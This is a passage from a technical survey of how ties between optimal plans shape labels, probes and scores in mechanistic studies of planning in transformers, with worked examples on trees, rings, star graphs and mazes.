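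In the same study, some models had a final stage of reinforcement learning without recorded plans, in which they got a reward of 1 for any shortest path and 0 for anything else. This reward treats tied plans equally, but unlike cross-entropy on random labels, it does not penalise a model for always choosing the same one. When Tong and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem and kept the shortest, the reinforcement-trained models still performed well below those that had only imitated recorded paths. Tong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have narrowed the range of paths the models produce. They did not count distinct shortest paths, so the result is only indirect evidence about ties.

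Their probe avoids the labelling problem because its target is the distance left to the end point. After any given number of moves, this distance is the same on every shortest path, so the builder's choice of path could not have made the probe's labels wrong, though it could still have influenced what the model learned. Tong and colleagues sorted distances from 1 to 20 into ten classes and trained a small two-layer network to predict the class from the activations. On a map left out of the probe's training data, its accuracy rose from 36% at the first layer to 86% at the sixth. They found no linear probe that worked well, which makes it harder to rule out that the two-layer probe computes some of the answer itself.

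## What is gained and lost by keeping only problems with one optimal plan?

A dataset builder can avoid choosing between tied plans by leaving out problems that have them. Every remaining problem then has one correct answer, so neither the solver's tie-breaking nor a coin flip can influence the label. Some of the most detailed accounts of planning inside transformers come from datasets of this kind. But problems with one optimal plan differ from other problems in ways that can determine which mechanism a model needs to learn.

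### Three ways to rule out ties

One way to ensure that each problem has only one optimal plan is to choose a structure in which ties cannot occur. A tree is a connected graph without loops, so there is only one route between any two nodes that doesn't double back. A maze without loops is a tree whose nodes are cells, and a star graph is a tree whose branches run outwards from a central node. Some graphs with loops also rule out ties, such as a ring with an odd number of nodes, where the two ways round between any pair of nodes always differ in length.

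Another way is to generate problems freely, count the optimal plans for each, and filter out any problem with more than one. This leaves a test set like the one Men and colleagues used for Blocksworld. A study of a single decision can use a weaker filter and keep every state that has only one optimal action, even if the optimal plans diverge later.

The builder can also break ties with random edge weights. Suppose a graph has m edges and every move costs 1. The builder gives each edge a random whole-number weight from 1 to N and uses these weights only to choose among paths that tie for the fewest moves. By the isolation lemma, a result from theoretical computer science, exactly one of these paths has the lowest total weight with probability at least 1 − m/N, however many paths tie. An open 10 × 10 board has 180 edges, so weights from 1 to 18,000 leave exactly one lowest-weight path at least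 99% of the time, even among the 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners.

If two paths tie for the lowest weight, some edge lies on one of them and not on the other. With the weights of all other edges fixed, the lightest path that uses this edge and the lightest path that avoids it can tie for only one value of that edge's weight, and the chance of drawing that value is at most 1/N. Adding up these chances over all m edges shows that the chance of a tie for the lowest weight is at most m/N.

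The weights must be assigned to moves between particular states. If they were assigned to actions, two orderings of the same independent actions would have the same total, so the weights could not distinguish them.

The effect of the weights on a study depends on whether the model sees them. If the prompt lists them, the problem has one optimal plan, but the model must now add up weights along each route instead of just counting moves. If the prompt leaves them out, the model still sees a tied problem, and the weights are just another tie-breaking rule. Weights that stay the same throughout the dataset work like canonical tie-breaking, since a model can learn which edges are more likely to appear in the labels. Fresh weights for each problem work like random tie-breaking, though not with equal probabilities. For a goal two columns right and one row down, with N large, RRD and DRR are each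 the gold label about 35.5% of the time and RDR about 29%.

### A tree and two rings

Two datasets can both have a single optimal plan for every problem and still require different abilities. Three small graphs illustrate this.

In a tree, only one route leads to the goal, so a model that finds any route has found the optimal plan without having to compute the route's length.

In a ring of five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, the shortest path from node 0 to node 2 goes through node 1 and takes two moves. The path the other way, through nodes 4 and 3, takes three. The optimal plan is unique, but because a longer path also reaches node 2, the model has to compare path lengths or search outwards from node 0 and stop when it first reaches node 2.

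In a ring of four nodes, both routes between opposite corners take two moves, so they tie.

The next table compares two hypothetical models on these problems. The "any route" model picks at random among the routes that never visit a node twice. The "shortest route" model always finds a shortest path and picks at random if there are several. The dataset records one optimal plan per problem, and the score is the share of problems where the model's plan exactly matches the recorded one.

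| Problem | "Any route" model | "Shortest route" model |
|---|---|---|
| Any two nodes of a tree | 100% | 100% |
| Nodes two apart in a five-node ring | 50% | 100% |
| Opposite corners of a four-node ring | 50% | 50% |

Only the five-node ring distinguishes the two models. A tree can show how a model follows connections and whether it works from the start or the goal, but not whether it compares routes. The five-node ring can reveal a mechanism that tracks distance. The four-node ring can show whether a model keeps both routes under consideration and how it chooses one, which no dataset without ties can show.

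In the five-node ring, the model could take a shortcut by checking which neighbour of the start is next to the goal. Larger odd rings make this harder. In a ring of 21 nodes, the two routes can be as close as 10 moves and 11.

Grid worlds cannot contain such a ring. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so the number of moves is either even for all routes between two given cells or odd for all of them. Any route longer than the shortest is therefore at least two moves longer.

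### A mechanism that climbs trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) chose trees for *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* because the path between two nodes is unique, so the labels don't depend on which search algorithm generates them. They drew binary trees at random from all those with 16 nodes and picked a leaf (a node without children) as the goal. The prompt lists each edge as a parent followed by its child, then gives the goal and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal.

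The researchers trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 trees. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. At each fork it has to choose a child at once, without writing down any intermediate steps. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it does this by backward chaining, which means working from the goal towards the root:

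1. The first layer copies each edge's parent to the position of the child's token. A linear probe could then read the whole edge from that position with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before the layer. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.) The same layer copies the goal to the final position, where the model produces its next output.
2. In each later layer, the attention head finds the edge whose child is the node that the chain has reached, and copies that edge's parent to the final position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. Each one climbs one level of the tree.
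3. With six layers, the chain can climb up to five levels. If it reaches the current node, it has also identified the child that leads to the goal.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations which should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is correct. Their hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes down the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They took pairs of trees that had the same node in that place and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. The share of performance that survives is

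(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where the three terms are the loss after the swap, the loss of a model that guesses evenly among all tokens, and the loss of the intact model. A harmless swap gives 100%. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100%.

On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do, but it failed for the last two layers, and the model made confident mistakes after the swap. Brinkmann and colleagues found two other mechanisms that help with these paths. In the first, the model builds pieces of path in parallel at token positions it does not otherwise need, and joins them at the end. Replacing the activations at those positions after layer four had no effect for paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five and a large effect beyond that. In the second, the last two layers favour children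 of the current node that are not leaves. This is only a rule of thumb, but it works well on long paths, which have fewer side branches in trees of this size.

The causal-scrubbing test depends on the tree structure. "The node three edges above the goal" describes exactly one node in a tree, because each node has only one parent. In a graph with tied paths, the same phrase could describe several nodes, and the researcher would have to decide which of them the two graphs should share.

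The mechanism also depends on the tree structure. A deduction head attends to the edge that ends at a given node, and in a tree there is only one. If a node had two parents, the head might attend to both edges and pass on a mixture, or it might favour one. Training on trees does not reward handling this case well. The difficulty would remain even with a single shortest path, since each node in the five-node ring has two neighbours and a backward step has to choose between them. The finding is therefore strong evidence about how this model solves trees, but tells us much less about how a transformer would choose between routes.

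### How much search does a tree require?

Trees also make it possible to prove what a transformer will learn. Each node below the root has one parent, so every step on the path from the goal to the root is a lookup with one possible answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that training can teach a transformer with one layer and one attention head to write out this path. The path from the root to the goal is harder, because a node can have several children. With two heads, the model learns to write the backward path first and then reverse it.

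Most proofs about learning to find paths concern trees, where there is at most one path between two nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) points out that in this setting "the need for genuine search is largely absent". A directed graph, whose edges can only be followed one way, may contain cycles and dead ends, so a search algorithm has to remember which nodes it has visited and decide when to turn back.

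Ma and Sojoudi show that this affects how large the network must be, where size is the number of heads times the width of the activations times the numerical precision. For depth-first search on dense graphs with N nodes, the size of a one-layer transformer must grow at least as fast as N². With two layers, growth of N log N is enough. The one-layer limit comes from the number of edges, which can be close to N² in a dense graph. A tree has only N − 1 edges, so the same limit does not follow for trees.

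Moving beyond trees also means that researchers must again choose which solution to use as the label. Depth-first search can visit a node's children in any order, and the path it finds need not be the shortest.

The remark about search applies best to models that can write out their steps, like the one Yang and colleagues analyse. Brinkmann and colleagues' model had to choose a child node before writing anything, which required tracing a chain of edges internally. A tree removes the need to compare routes, but a model may still have to look many steps ahead.

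### Star graphs and exact control of depth

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on star graphs, which have k branches, each a chain of m nodes leading away from a central source. The target is the node at the end of one branch, and the model has to name the first node on that branch.

All the branches have the same length, the node numbers are random, and the prompt lists the edges in random order. Nothing about the source's neighbours distinguishes the correct one, so a model that only knows which nodes they are can't exceed 1/k accuracy. Only the chain of edges connects the correct neighbour to the target, so a model that reliably beats 1/k on new graphs must have used that chain. Random trees do not give this guarantee, because their branches differ in length and a rule about leaves can improve a guess.

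Xu and colleagues left out m = 2, because the correct answer is then right next to the target and the model can find it with a single lookup. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they rescaled accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as able to plan at depth m if its skill was significantly above chance, at a significance level of 1 in 100,000, for at least one number of branches.

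In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers on this task to output the whole branch and found that they did no better than chance. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes the failure to the model seeing the correct preceding nodes as it learns to predict each one. It can then predict every node after the first by looking up one edge, so it learns to plan only from predicting the first. On a branch of four nodes, it can predict three without planning, so a unique label does not guarantee a useful training signal.

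Frydenlund also shows that small changes make the task learnable, at least on small graphs. One is to hide some of the earlier nodes during training, so that the model has to follow several edges at once. Another is to list the edges of each branch in order, though mixed with those of other branches, so that the model never has to link an edge to a predecessor that appears later in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues trained models on the first node only, and on one depth at a time. The models could not write out intermediate steps. The next table shows the greatest depth at which each model did better than chance.

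| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's limit helps to explain the earlier failure. The smallest graphs on which Frydenlund confirmed the failure had four nodes per branch after the source, one more than the small transformer in the table could handle.

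These limits apply to what a model discovers in training, and it may be able to carry out a deeper search than it can discover. Models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned at depth five also beat chance at depths of up to eight, although training directly at depths six to eight failed. Models they trained to write out the backward path solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. The amount of training data varied from 100,000 graphs for the small transformer to 100 for GPT-4o, so the differences between models are not due to size alone.

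To find out how the small transformer solves the task, Xu and colleagues measured its backtracking ratio, which is the share of the final token's attention to edges, summed over all layers, that falls on the path between target and source. If attention is spread evenly over k branches, the ratio is about 1/k. At depth four, where the model fails, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/k. At depth three, where the model succeeds with up to five branches, the ratio was well above 1/k for three or more branches. With two branches it stayed near one half even though the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may follow one branch and choose the other if the target isn't there.

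The ratio is consistent with a model that traces the path back from the target, but it is weaker evidence than causal scrubbing because the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed. The ratio also requires a unique path, because with two optimal routes, a model that traced only one would score differently depending on whether the researcher counted the other route's edges as on the path.

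Star graphs are also convenient for patching, because moving the target to the end of another branch changes one token and leaves every edge in place, and both prompts have exactly one correct answer. Mistakes are easy to interpret too. 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors beyond its training depth were nodes on the correct branch that were not next to the source. The model had apparently traced the right branch but stopped too early.

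### Mazes without loops

Much of the interpretability work on mazes has used trees too. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues planned to look for search inside maze-solving transformers. They generated most of their mazes by randomised depth-first search. The program starts at a random cell and keeps moving to a random unvisited neighbour, removing the wall between the two cells each time. At a dead end it goes back to the last cell with unvisited neighbours. It removes one wall for each new cell after the first, so a 6 × 6 maze has 36 cells, 35 openings and no loops.

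One mechanism the team expected to find works only in mazes without loops. A network can repeatedly discard every cell that has just one remaining neighbour, apart from the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this removes all the dead ends and leaves only the solution. In a ring, it discards nothing because every cell has two neighbours, so both routes remain. Finding this mechanism would explain how the model solves the mazes in its training set, but the model would need another mechanism to choose between two routes. The team therefore planned tests on mazes with loops and on an open field.

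Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reported the first results in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. In their best model, linear probes could reconstruct nearly all of a maze's walls from the activations at a single token, just before the model began its path. In a smaller model, they found an attention head that attends mainly to cells one step away through an opening. Both findings concern the maze's layout, so their labels would be equally well defined in a maze with several optimal paths.

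The unique paths made some behavioural scores easy to interpret. On 6 × 6 mazes without loops, the best model reproduced the exact path in 82.4% of cases, and 84.0% of its paths obeyed the walls. It chose correctly at the first fork in 86.7% of cases, compared with 99.2% at a random step before the end of the path. Most steps in such a maze follow a corridor, so an average over all steps can hide poor performance where the model has to choose.

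The researchers also tested mazes after reopening each closed connection with a probability of 10%. A 6 × 6 maze has 25 closed connections, so this adds 2.5 openings on average, and each one creates a loop. Exact matches fell to 70.7%, while the share of paths that obeyed the walls rose slightly to 87.1%. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the exact score is only a lower bound for these mazes, because some have several shortest paths. The wider gap between the two scores could come from equally short paths or from longer detours, which these scores do not distinguish.

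Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, then changed what a model represents. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. In one model, each connection in the maze had its own feature. In a second model, all the connections also shared one additional feature. When the researchers switched on the feature for a missing connection, the models often acted as if the passage were open. The second model did so in 35% of cases.

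A unique solution is harder to preserve in experiments that change the maze. If a maze links all its cells without loops, opening another passage always creates a loop and closing one always cuts the maze in two, so the changed maze may have tied routes or no route. To keep exactly one route in both versions, a researcher can open a passage and close a different one on the resulting loop, but moving the goal and leaving the maze unchanged is simpler.

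Nolte and colleagues trained models on loop-free mazes generated by depth-first search and on Lehnert and colleagues' mazes, which have fixed A* labels but can have several shortest paths. They compared ordinary next-token training with an objective that hides a random share of the path and trains the model to fill it in. The next table gives the share of exact matches. The results for next-token training on the A* mazes are from Lehnert and colleagues.

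| Mazes | Training | Parameters | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Next token | 8 million | 45.2% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Loop-free | Filling gaps | 8 million | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Possible ties | Next token | 15 million | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Possible ties | Filling gaps | 8 million | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

Having only one solution evidently doesn't make a maze easy. On 10 × 10 boards, models trained on next-token prediction did far worse on the loop-free mazes. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because the loop-free mazes, generated by depth-first search, also have much longer paths, and the two kinds of maze were tested with different text formats and model sizes.

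Nolte and colleagues display some of the model's failures on the 20 × 20 mazes with possible ties, and two of these wrong answers are paths just as short as the one A* chose. They conclude that the model had not fully learned how A* breaks ties. The effect on the score was small. The model failed on 4.8% of these mazes, and in about half of the failures its output could not be read as a path, so other shortest paths can account for at most about 2.4 percentage points.

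### What a filter leaves behind

Removing problems with several optimal plans may leave a narrow dataset, even if the original problems were varied. The open grid is the extreme case, because only straight-line plans remain, each repeating a single move. A probe needs only the goal's direction and distance to predict the whole plan. A model trained on these problems could learn to move towards the goal until it reaches it, and never need to combine horizontal and vertical moves.

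The remaining problems also have shorter optimal plans. Suppose the agent starts in a corner of an n × n board and the goal is equally likely to be in any other cell. The average distance to the goal is n²/(n + 1) before filtering and n/2 afterwards. On a 10 × 10 board, the average falls from 9.1 moves to 5, and the longest plan falls from 18 moves to 9. If a model did better on the filtered set, the reason could be the shorter distances rather than the absence of ties.

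Walls reduce this effect but don't always remove it. If the centre of a 3 × 3 board is blocked, the other cells form a ring of eight. Keeping only problems with one optimal plan then discards just those whose start and goal are four moves apart, which are the longest problems on the board. The longest problems are also the ones discarded in every other ring with an even number of nodes.

Outside grids, keeping only problems with one optimal plan also discards those in which independent actions can be done in either order. In Blocksworld, for example, this removes any problem that requires one move in each of two separate towers. In the remaining problems, every step depends on the one before. Researchers can use them to study how a model handles a strict sequence, but not how it handles goals that it can pursue in any order.

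A dataset builder can limit the damage from filtering by sampling the filtered and unfiltered sets so that they have the same mix of distances. It also helps to keep some loops and choose endpoints with only one shortest path between them. On the ring of eight cells, for example, if the start and goal are three moves apart, the other route takes five moves. The label is then as unambiguous as in a tree, but the model still has to choose the shorter of two routes.

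## How does scoring against all optimal answers change the result?

With set-valued labels, a dataset builder can keep tied problems without choosing between their solutions. This corrects the worst errors of a fixed rule. On an open 10 × 10 board, the model that always goes down first matched only 18% of the "right before down" labels, although all its plans were optimal. It scores 100% when any optimal answer counts. But different ways of comparing a model's output with a set of answers can rank the same models differently.

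### Four scores for one state

Suppose an agent can move in four directions, and right and down are both optimal. A researcher who knows how likely the model is to make each move can score the model in at least four ways.

1. Membership: check whether the model's most likely move is in the optimal-action set.
2. Total probability: add up the model's probabilities for all the moves in the set. The total, P, is the chance that a move sampled from the model is optimal.
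3. Success in any of several samples: draw n moves and count the state as solved if at least one is optimal, as in Lehnert and colleagues' any-optimal-64 criterion. If the draws are independent, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.
4. Divergence from uniform: measure how far the model's probabilities are from an even split over the optimal moves. Arghal and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2, or 0.69 nats, when they have no moves in common. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give.)

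The next table applies all four to some hypothetical models.

| Model's choice of move | Most likely move is optimal | Total probability | Any of 5 samples | Divergence from uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 50%, down 50% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Right 90%, down 10% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Right 100% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Right 40%, each other move 20% | Yes | 60% | 99% | 0.17 |

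The model in the last row makes a bad move 40% of the time. The membership score does not reflect these errors, and success in any of five samples barely does. This model even scores better on divergence than the one that always moves right, which never makes a mistake. Divergence from uniform therefore depends on both how often the model errs and how evenly it divides its choices among the optimal moves. A study that reports divergence needs to report one of the other scores too.

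Success in any of several samples also doesn't measure variety, since all the successes could be the same plan. Kujawa and colleagues therefore drew five solutions per graph and reported how many were distinct and how many were valid. On 64-node graphs, one of their methods for sampling shortest-path trees from the network's predictions produced five different trees nearly every time, but only 40% of the trees were valid.

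The same scores can be applied to whole plans, but a model can score well per step and poorly per plan. If a model makes an optimal move 95% of the time, independently at each step, it completes an 18-move plan without a mistake in only about 40% (0.95¹⁸) of attempts.

Total probability is useful for comparing models trained on different kinds of solution. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares transformers that write out their reasoning before giving a shortest path. One was trained on efficient traces that resemble dynamic programming, and another on inefficient traces that resemble depth-first search. Each model's score is its probability of returning an optimal path, regardless of the reasoning before it. With 200,000 training examples, only the model trained on inefficient traces generalized robustly to new graphs. Scoring by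 exact match to either kind of trace would have favoured the model trained on it.

### Three targets for a probe

A probe can also train on the whole set of optimal actions, for example by having a separate yes-or-no output for each action. Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017) trained a planning network on labels of this kind in *Action Schema Networks*. An action's label is 1 if taking it and then acting optimally has the lowest expected cost of any available action, and 0 otherwise.

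The alternative is a probe that divides a total probability of 1 among the actions. If the optimal-action set contains k actions and the probe gives action i the probability pᵢ, two possible losses are

summed loss = −log Σ pᵢ

cross-entropy to uniform = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ,

where both sums run over the optimal actions only.

*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki et al., 2023) distinguishes two tasks using an example about safe routes through dangerous terrain. In multi-label learning, the model has to identify all the safe routes, while in what the paper calls disjunctive supervision, it only has to find one. Likewise, a probe with yes-or-no outputs has to identify every optimal action, while a probe trained on the summed loss only has to find one.

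Suppose right and down are both optimal, and the probe gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The summed loss is −log(0.9 + 0.1) = 0, the lowest possible value. *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (2018) describes the same property in image classification. If the label is "dog", the loss is 0 whenever all the probability is on dog breeds, regardless of how it is divided among them. Cross-entropy to a uniform target over the two actions is −½ log 0.9 − ½ log 0.1 = 1.20 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.69 when each action has a probability of one half.

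The two losses are closely related. Let P again be the total probability on the set, let q be the probabilities within the set after dividing them by P, and let u be the uniform distribution over the set. Then

cross-entropy to uniform = −log P + log k + KL(u‖q).

The first term is the summed loss, the second depends only on the number of optimal actions, and the third penalizes dividing the probability unevenly among those actions. In the example they are 0, 0.69 and 0.51. The excess over the minimum comes entirely from the preference for going right, which is not a mistake.

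Yes-or-no labels can lead to the same penalty. In Toyer and colleagues' network, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so two tied actions that are both labelled 1 cannot both reach it. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 2.41 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.39. Both figures are exactly twice the corresponding cross-entropy to a uniform distribution over the two actions. A probe avoids this penalty if it computes each action's probability independently, because both probabilities can then approach 1.

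The summed loss has no such penalty, but training on it can create a preference that the model under study does not have. Zombori and colleagues prove this for softmax regression, which has the same form as a linear probe that chooses between actions. If such a classifier trains on one example with several accepted answers, all the probability ends up on the accepted answer that was most likely before training. This happens because each training step raises an accepted answer's raw score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely one's lead keeps growing. In one of their demonstrations, 3 of 100 answers were accepted, and the one that was most likely at the start ended up with all the probability.

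A probe may therefore assign 90% to "right" in a tied state because of its random starting weights. The probe also trains on states with a single optimal action, and these affect how it divides probability in the tied ones. Neither influence depends on which action the model tends to choose. Researchers can test for the effect of the starting weights by retraining the probe from several random starts and seeing whether the split changes.

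Zombori and colleagues propose a different loss, Libra-loss, that keeps the ratios between accepted answers as they were before each training step. It is better than the summed loss at finding an answer that suits several examples. In one test, the same input appeared with the accepted sets {A, B} and {A, C}, and training began from a point that favoured B and C. With 100 possible answers, in all 10 trials the summed loss failed to settle on A, while Libra-loss found it reliably. For a probe, however, the preserved ratios come from the probe's random initial weights, so they are no better as evidence of the model's preferences.

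### The level of guessing

A label that includes every optimal action is easier to match by chance. If two of four actions are optimal, a random guess matches the label 50% of the time, compared with 25% when the dataset records only one. In general, if k of A actions are optimal, a random guess matches with probability k/A.

The chance level therefore rises with the share of ties. For an agent in the top-left corner of an open n × n board, with the goal equally likely to be in any other cell, a random choice among the four directions is optimal with probability n/(2(n + 1)). The next table compares this probability with that for always answering "right".

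| Board | Random guess, one recorded move | Random guess, set-valued label | Always "right", set-valued label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25% | 42% | 83% |
| 10 × 10 | 25% | 45% | 91% |
| 20 × 20 | 25% | 48% | 95% |

Always answering "right" scores the same as it does under "right before down" labels, so accepting every optimal move does not remove the advantage of a constant answer. Yes-or-no outputs have the same problem. On the 10 × 10 board, a probe that always answers yes for right and down and no for up and left gets 95% of its outputs correct without using the activations. Choosing the starting cell at random helps, because always answering "right" then scores 45% on the 10 × 10 board, no better than a random guess.

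One way to correct for chance is the rescaling that Xu and colleagues used for star graphs, (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c here is the accuracy of random guessing on the same states. On the 10 × 10 board, 70% accuracy becomes 0.45 with set-valued labels and 0.60 with one recorded move as the label.

This correction is not always enough. On the 10 × 10 board, always answering "right" from the corner still gets a corrected score of 0.83. Reporting accuracy separately for each set size reveals the problem, because the constant answer is correct in every state with two optimal moves but in only half of those with one. When two moves are optimal from the corner, they are also the only legal moves, so only the states with a single optimal move can show whether the probe has found anything.

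### One recorded path, scored against all of them

Cohen and colleagues recorded one shortest path per sample but scored their models by the total probability assigned to all the shortest paths. They generated about 12 million structurally distinct graphs of 3 to 10 nodes and set aside 20% for testing. For each pair of nodes, they computed a shortest path in each direction and kept only one, so that the model could not reverse a path it had seen. They balanced the samples by path length and graph size as far as they could, which left about 1 million for training and 500,000 for testing.

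Two-layer models did very well with 1, 2, 4 or 8 attention heads, while one-layer models could not learn the task. The weakest result was for the one-head model on paths of six nodes, where almost all the totals were still above 95%. More heads made the models more accurate. When a model failed, it had usually given some probability to paths only slightly longer than the shortest.

Counting only the recorded path as correct would have produced a much lower score on problems with several shortest paths. The models divided their probability unevenly among those paths, so when they gave the most probability to one that wasn't recorded, a correct answer would have counted as an error.

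The total doesn't show how it is divided between the optimal paths. A total of 99% could mean 49.5% for each of two paths, 98% for one and 1% for the other, or a preference that changes whenever the nodes are renumbered. Cohen and colleagues' separate analysis of individual paths rules out an even split, but three details affect how to interpret that analysis.

- They ranked the paths by probability before averaging over problems. With two paths and a total near 100%, the higher-ranked one must have about half of the probability or more. The favourite's average share of more than 50% is therefore more informative when there are seven paths.
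- They computed the probabilities at a temperature of 0.7, a sampling setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. At a single fork, it turns a 60–40 preference into 64–36, so the model's own preferences are somewhat weaker than the reported ones.
- The averages do not show whether a model has the same favourite after a renumbering. Repeating the measurement on many renumbered copies of one graph would separate a preference for a particular route from a reaction to the details of the prompt.

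### The algorithm behind the score

To find the method that the models use, Cohen and colleagues then compared the vectors that a model stores for each edge after its first layer with coordinates from spectral graph theory. These coordinates come from the line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The line graph's normalized Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where nodes i and j are linked, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of links at node i. The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge its coordinates, which tend to be similar for edges that are close in the graph.

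The researchers measured the distance between every pair of edges in the model's vectors, averaged over 100 renumberings, and did the same with the spectral coordinates. In 10,000 test samples, the two sets of distances had a cosine similarity of up to 0.93 for the one-head model, 0.91 for two and four heads and 0.83 for eight, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers combined this result with what they had found about the attention heads for the current node and the target, and derived an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation:

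1. Compute the spectral coordinates of every edge.
2. Measure the distance from each edge at the current node to each edge at the target.
3. Find the closest pair, cross the edge at the current node that belongs to it, and repeat from the new node until the target is reached.

The researchers also used the algorithm to predict that a model would need vectors with at least 45 entries to represent all the coordinates, because a graph of ten nodes can have 45 edges. Models with 64 entries learned the task, while a model with 32 learned it only when the researchers limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges. This supports their account, although a narrow model could also fail for other reasons. The similarity in distances also does not by itself show that the model uses them.

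The algorithm's accuracy of 99.32% is almost the same as the model's, but the two figures may not be comparable. A single eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs. Cohen and colleagues used more for the others, and they describe their counts as the numbers "needed for SLN to successfully find the shortest path". If they added eigenvectors for each graph until the algorithm succeeded, they configured it using the correct answer, which the model does not have.

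Even with a fixed number of eigenvectors, the algorithm and the model could score similarly while choosing different paths. In a ring of four nodes, numbered 0 to 3, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue has two eigenvectors, which place the four edges at the corners of a square. On the way from node 0 to node 2, the closest pair of edges through node 1 is as far apart as the closest pair through node 3. The algorithm does not determine which route to take, and a computer program would choose by an incidental detail such as the order of the edges. Both routes count as correct, so the choice does not affect the score. However, the trained models are more likely to choose some tied paths than others, and the algorithm does not explain why. A stricter test would compare the algorithm's path with the model's most likely path on tied problems alone.

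The spectral coordinates come from the graph, so they do not depend on which path the dataset records. The distances in Tong and colleagues' work do not depend on the recorded path either.

### Detecting distance and detecting a choice

Probes trained on set-valued labels are well suited to detecting information about distance. A probe can identify all the optimal actions if the activations contain the distance to the goal after each possible move, because the optimal actions are those with the smallest distance. If the activations contain only the move the model is about to make, the probe can identify that move as optimal but can't determine whether another is equally good.

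*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) uses ideas from reinforcement learning to draw a related distinction between internal summaries of the world that preserve the long-term value of every action and those that preserve only enough to recover an optimal policy. The values determine the set of optimal actions, and that set and a tie-breaking rule together determine the single recorded action, but neither step can be reversed. An agent needs only one optimal action to succeed, so a yes-or-no probe tests for more information than good planning requires. If the probe fails, the model may still be planning well.

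A probe can predict the full set of optimal moves without any comparison of routes, because the set may follow from something simpler than distances. On an open grid where the goal is never to the left or above, the full set adds only one bit to the "right before down" label, which is whether the goal is further down.

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at a single token to predict the distance to the goal from every cell of a 5 × 5 grid. Cells where a known obstacle forces a detour make a better test, and there the probe was much more accurate than the Manhattan distance, so the activations contain more than the goal's position. The distances from all cells to the goal determine the set of optimal actions in every state, including states with ties.

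*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that distance can be too easy for a probe to predict. In a large maze, a multilayer probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 when it predicted distance from the goal's raw coordinates, from a random transformation of them or from a learned representation. Any representation that identifies the goal gives a powerful enough probe what it needs to work out the distance itself. This is most likely when all the data come from one maze, since the probe can then learn the layout. A new layout for each problem and a linear probe reduce the risk. Running the same probe on the model's input, or on a random transformation of it, provides a baseline.

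The model may also choose its moves without using the distances that the probe finds. When Luo and colleagues changed activations along the probe's directions, the effect on the model's choices was small and inconsistent. Changes modelled on how activations naturally differ when an obstacle alters the distances had more consistent effects, especially in later layers. A set-valued target can therefore lead a researcher to the part of the network that represents distance and away from the part that selects the move.

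This criticism does not apply if the question is whether the model represents which moves are optimal. Set-valued labels are then the correct choice because they ignore which optimal move the model picks. A model can represent right and down as equally good and still pick either one. A label that marks one of them as wrong would mix what the model represents with an arbitrary tendency to pick one or the other.

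Labels that include every optimal move are the wrong choice for testing whether the model has settled on a route before it moves. If a probe finds that both first moves are optimal in a tied state, its output is the same whether the model has planned one complete route or is keeping both open. Labels from other states cannot resolve this, because they don't record which route the model will take either.

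### Storing actions instead of plans

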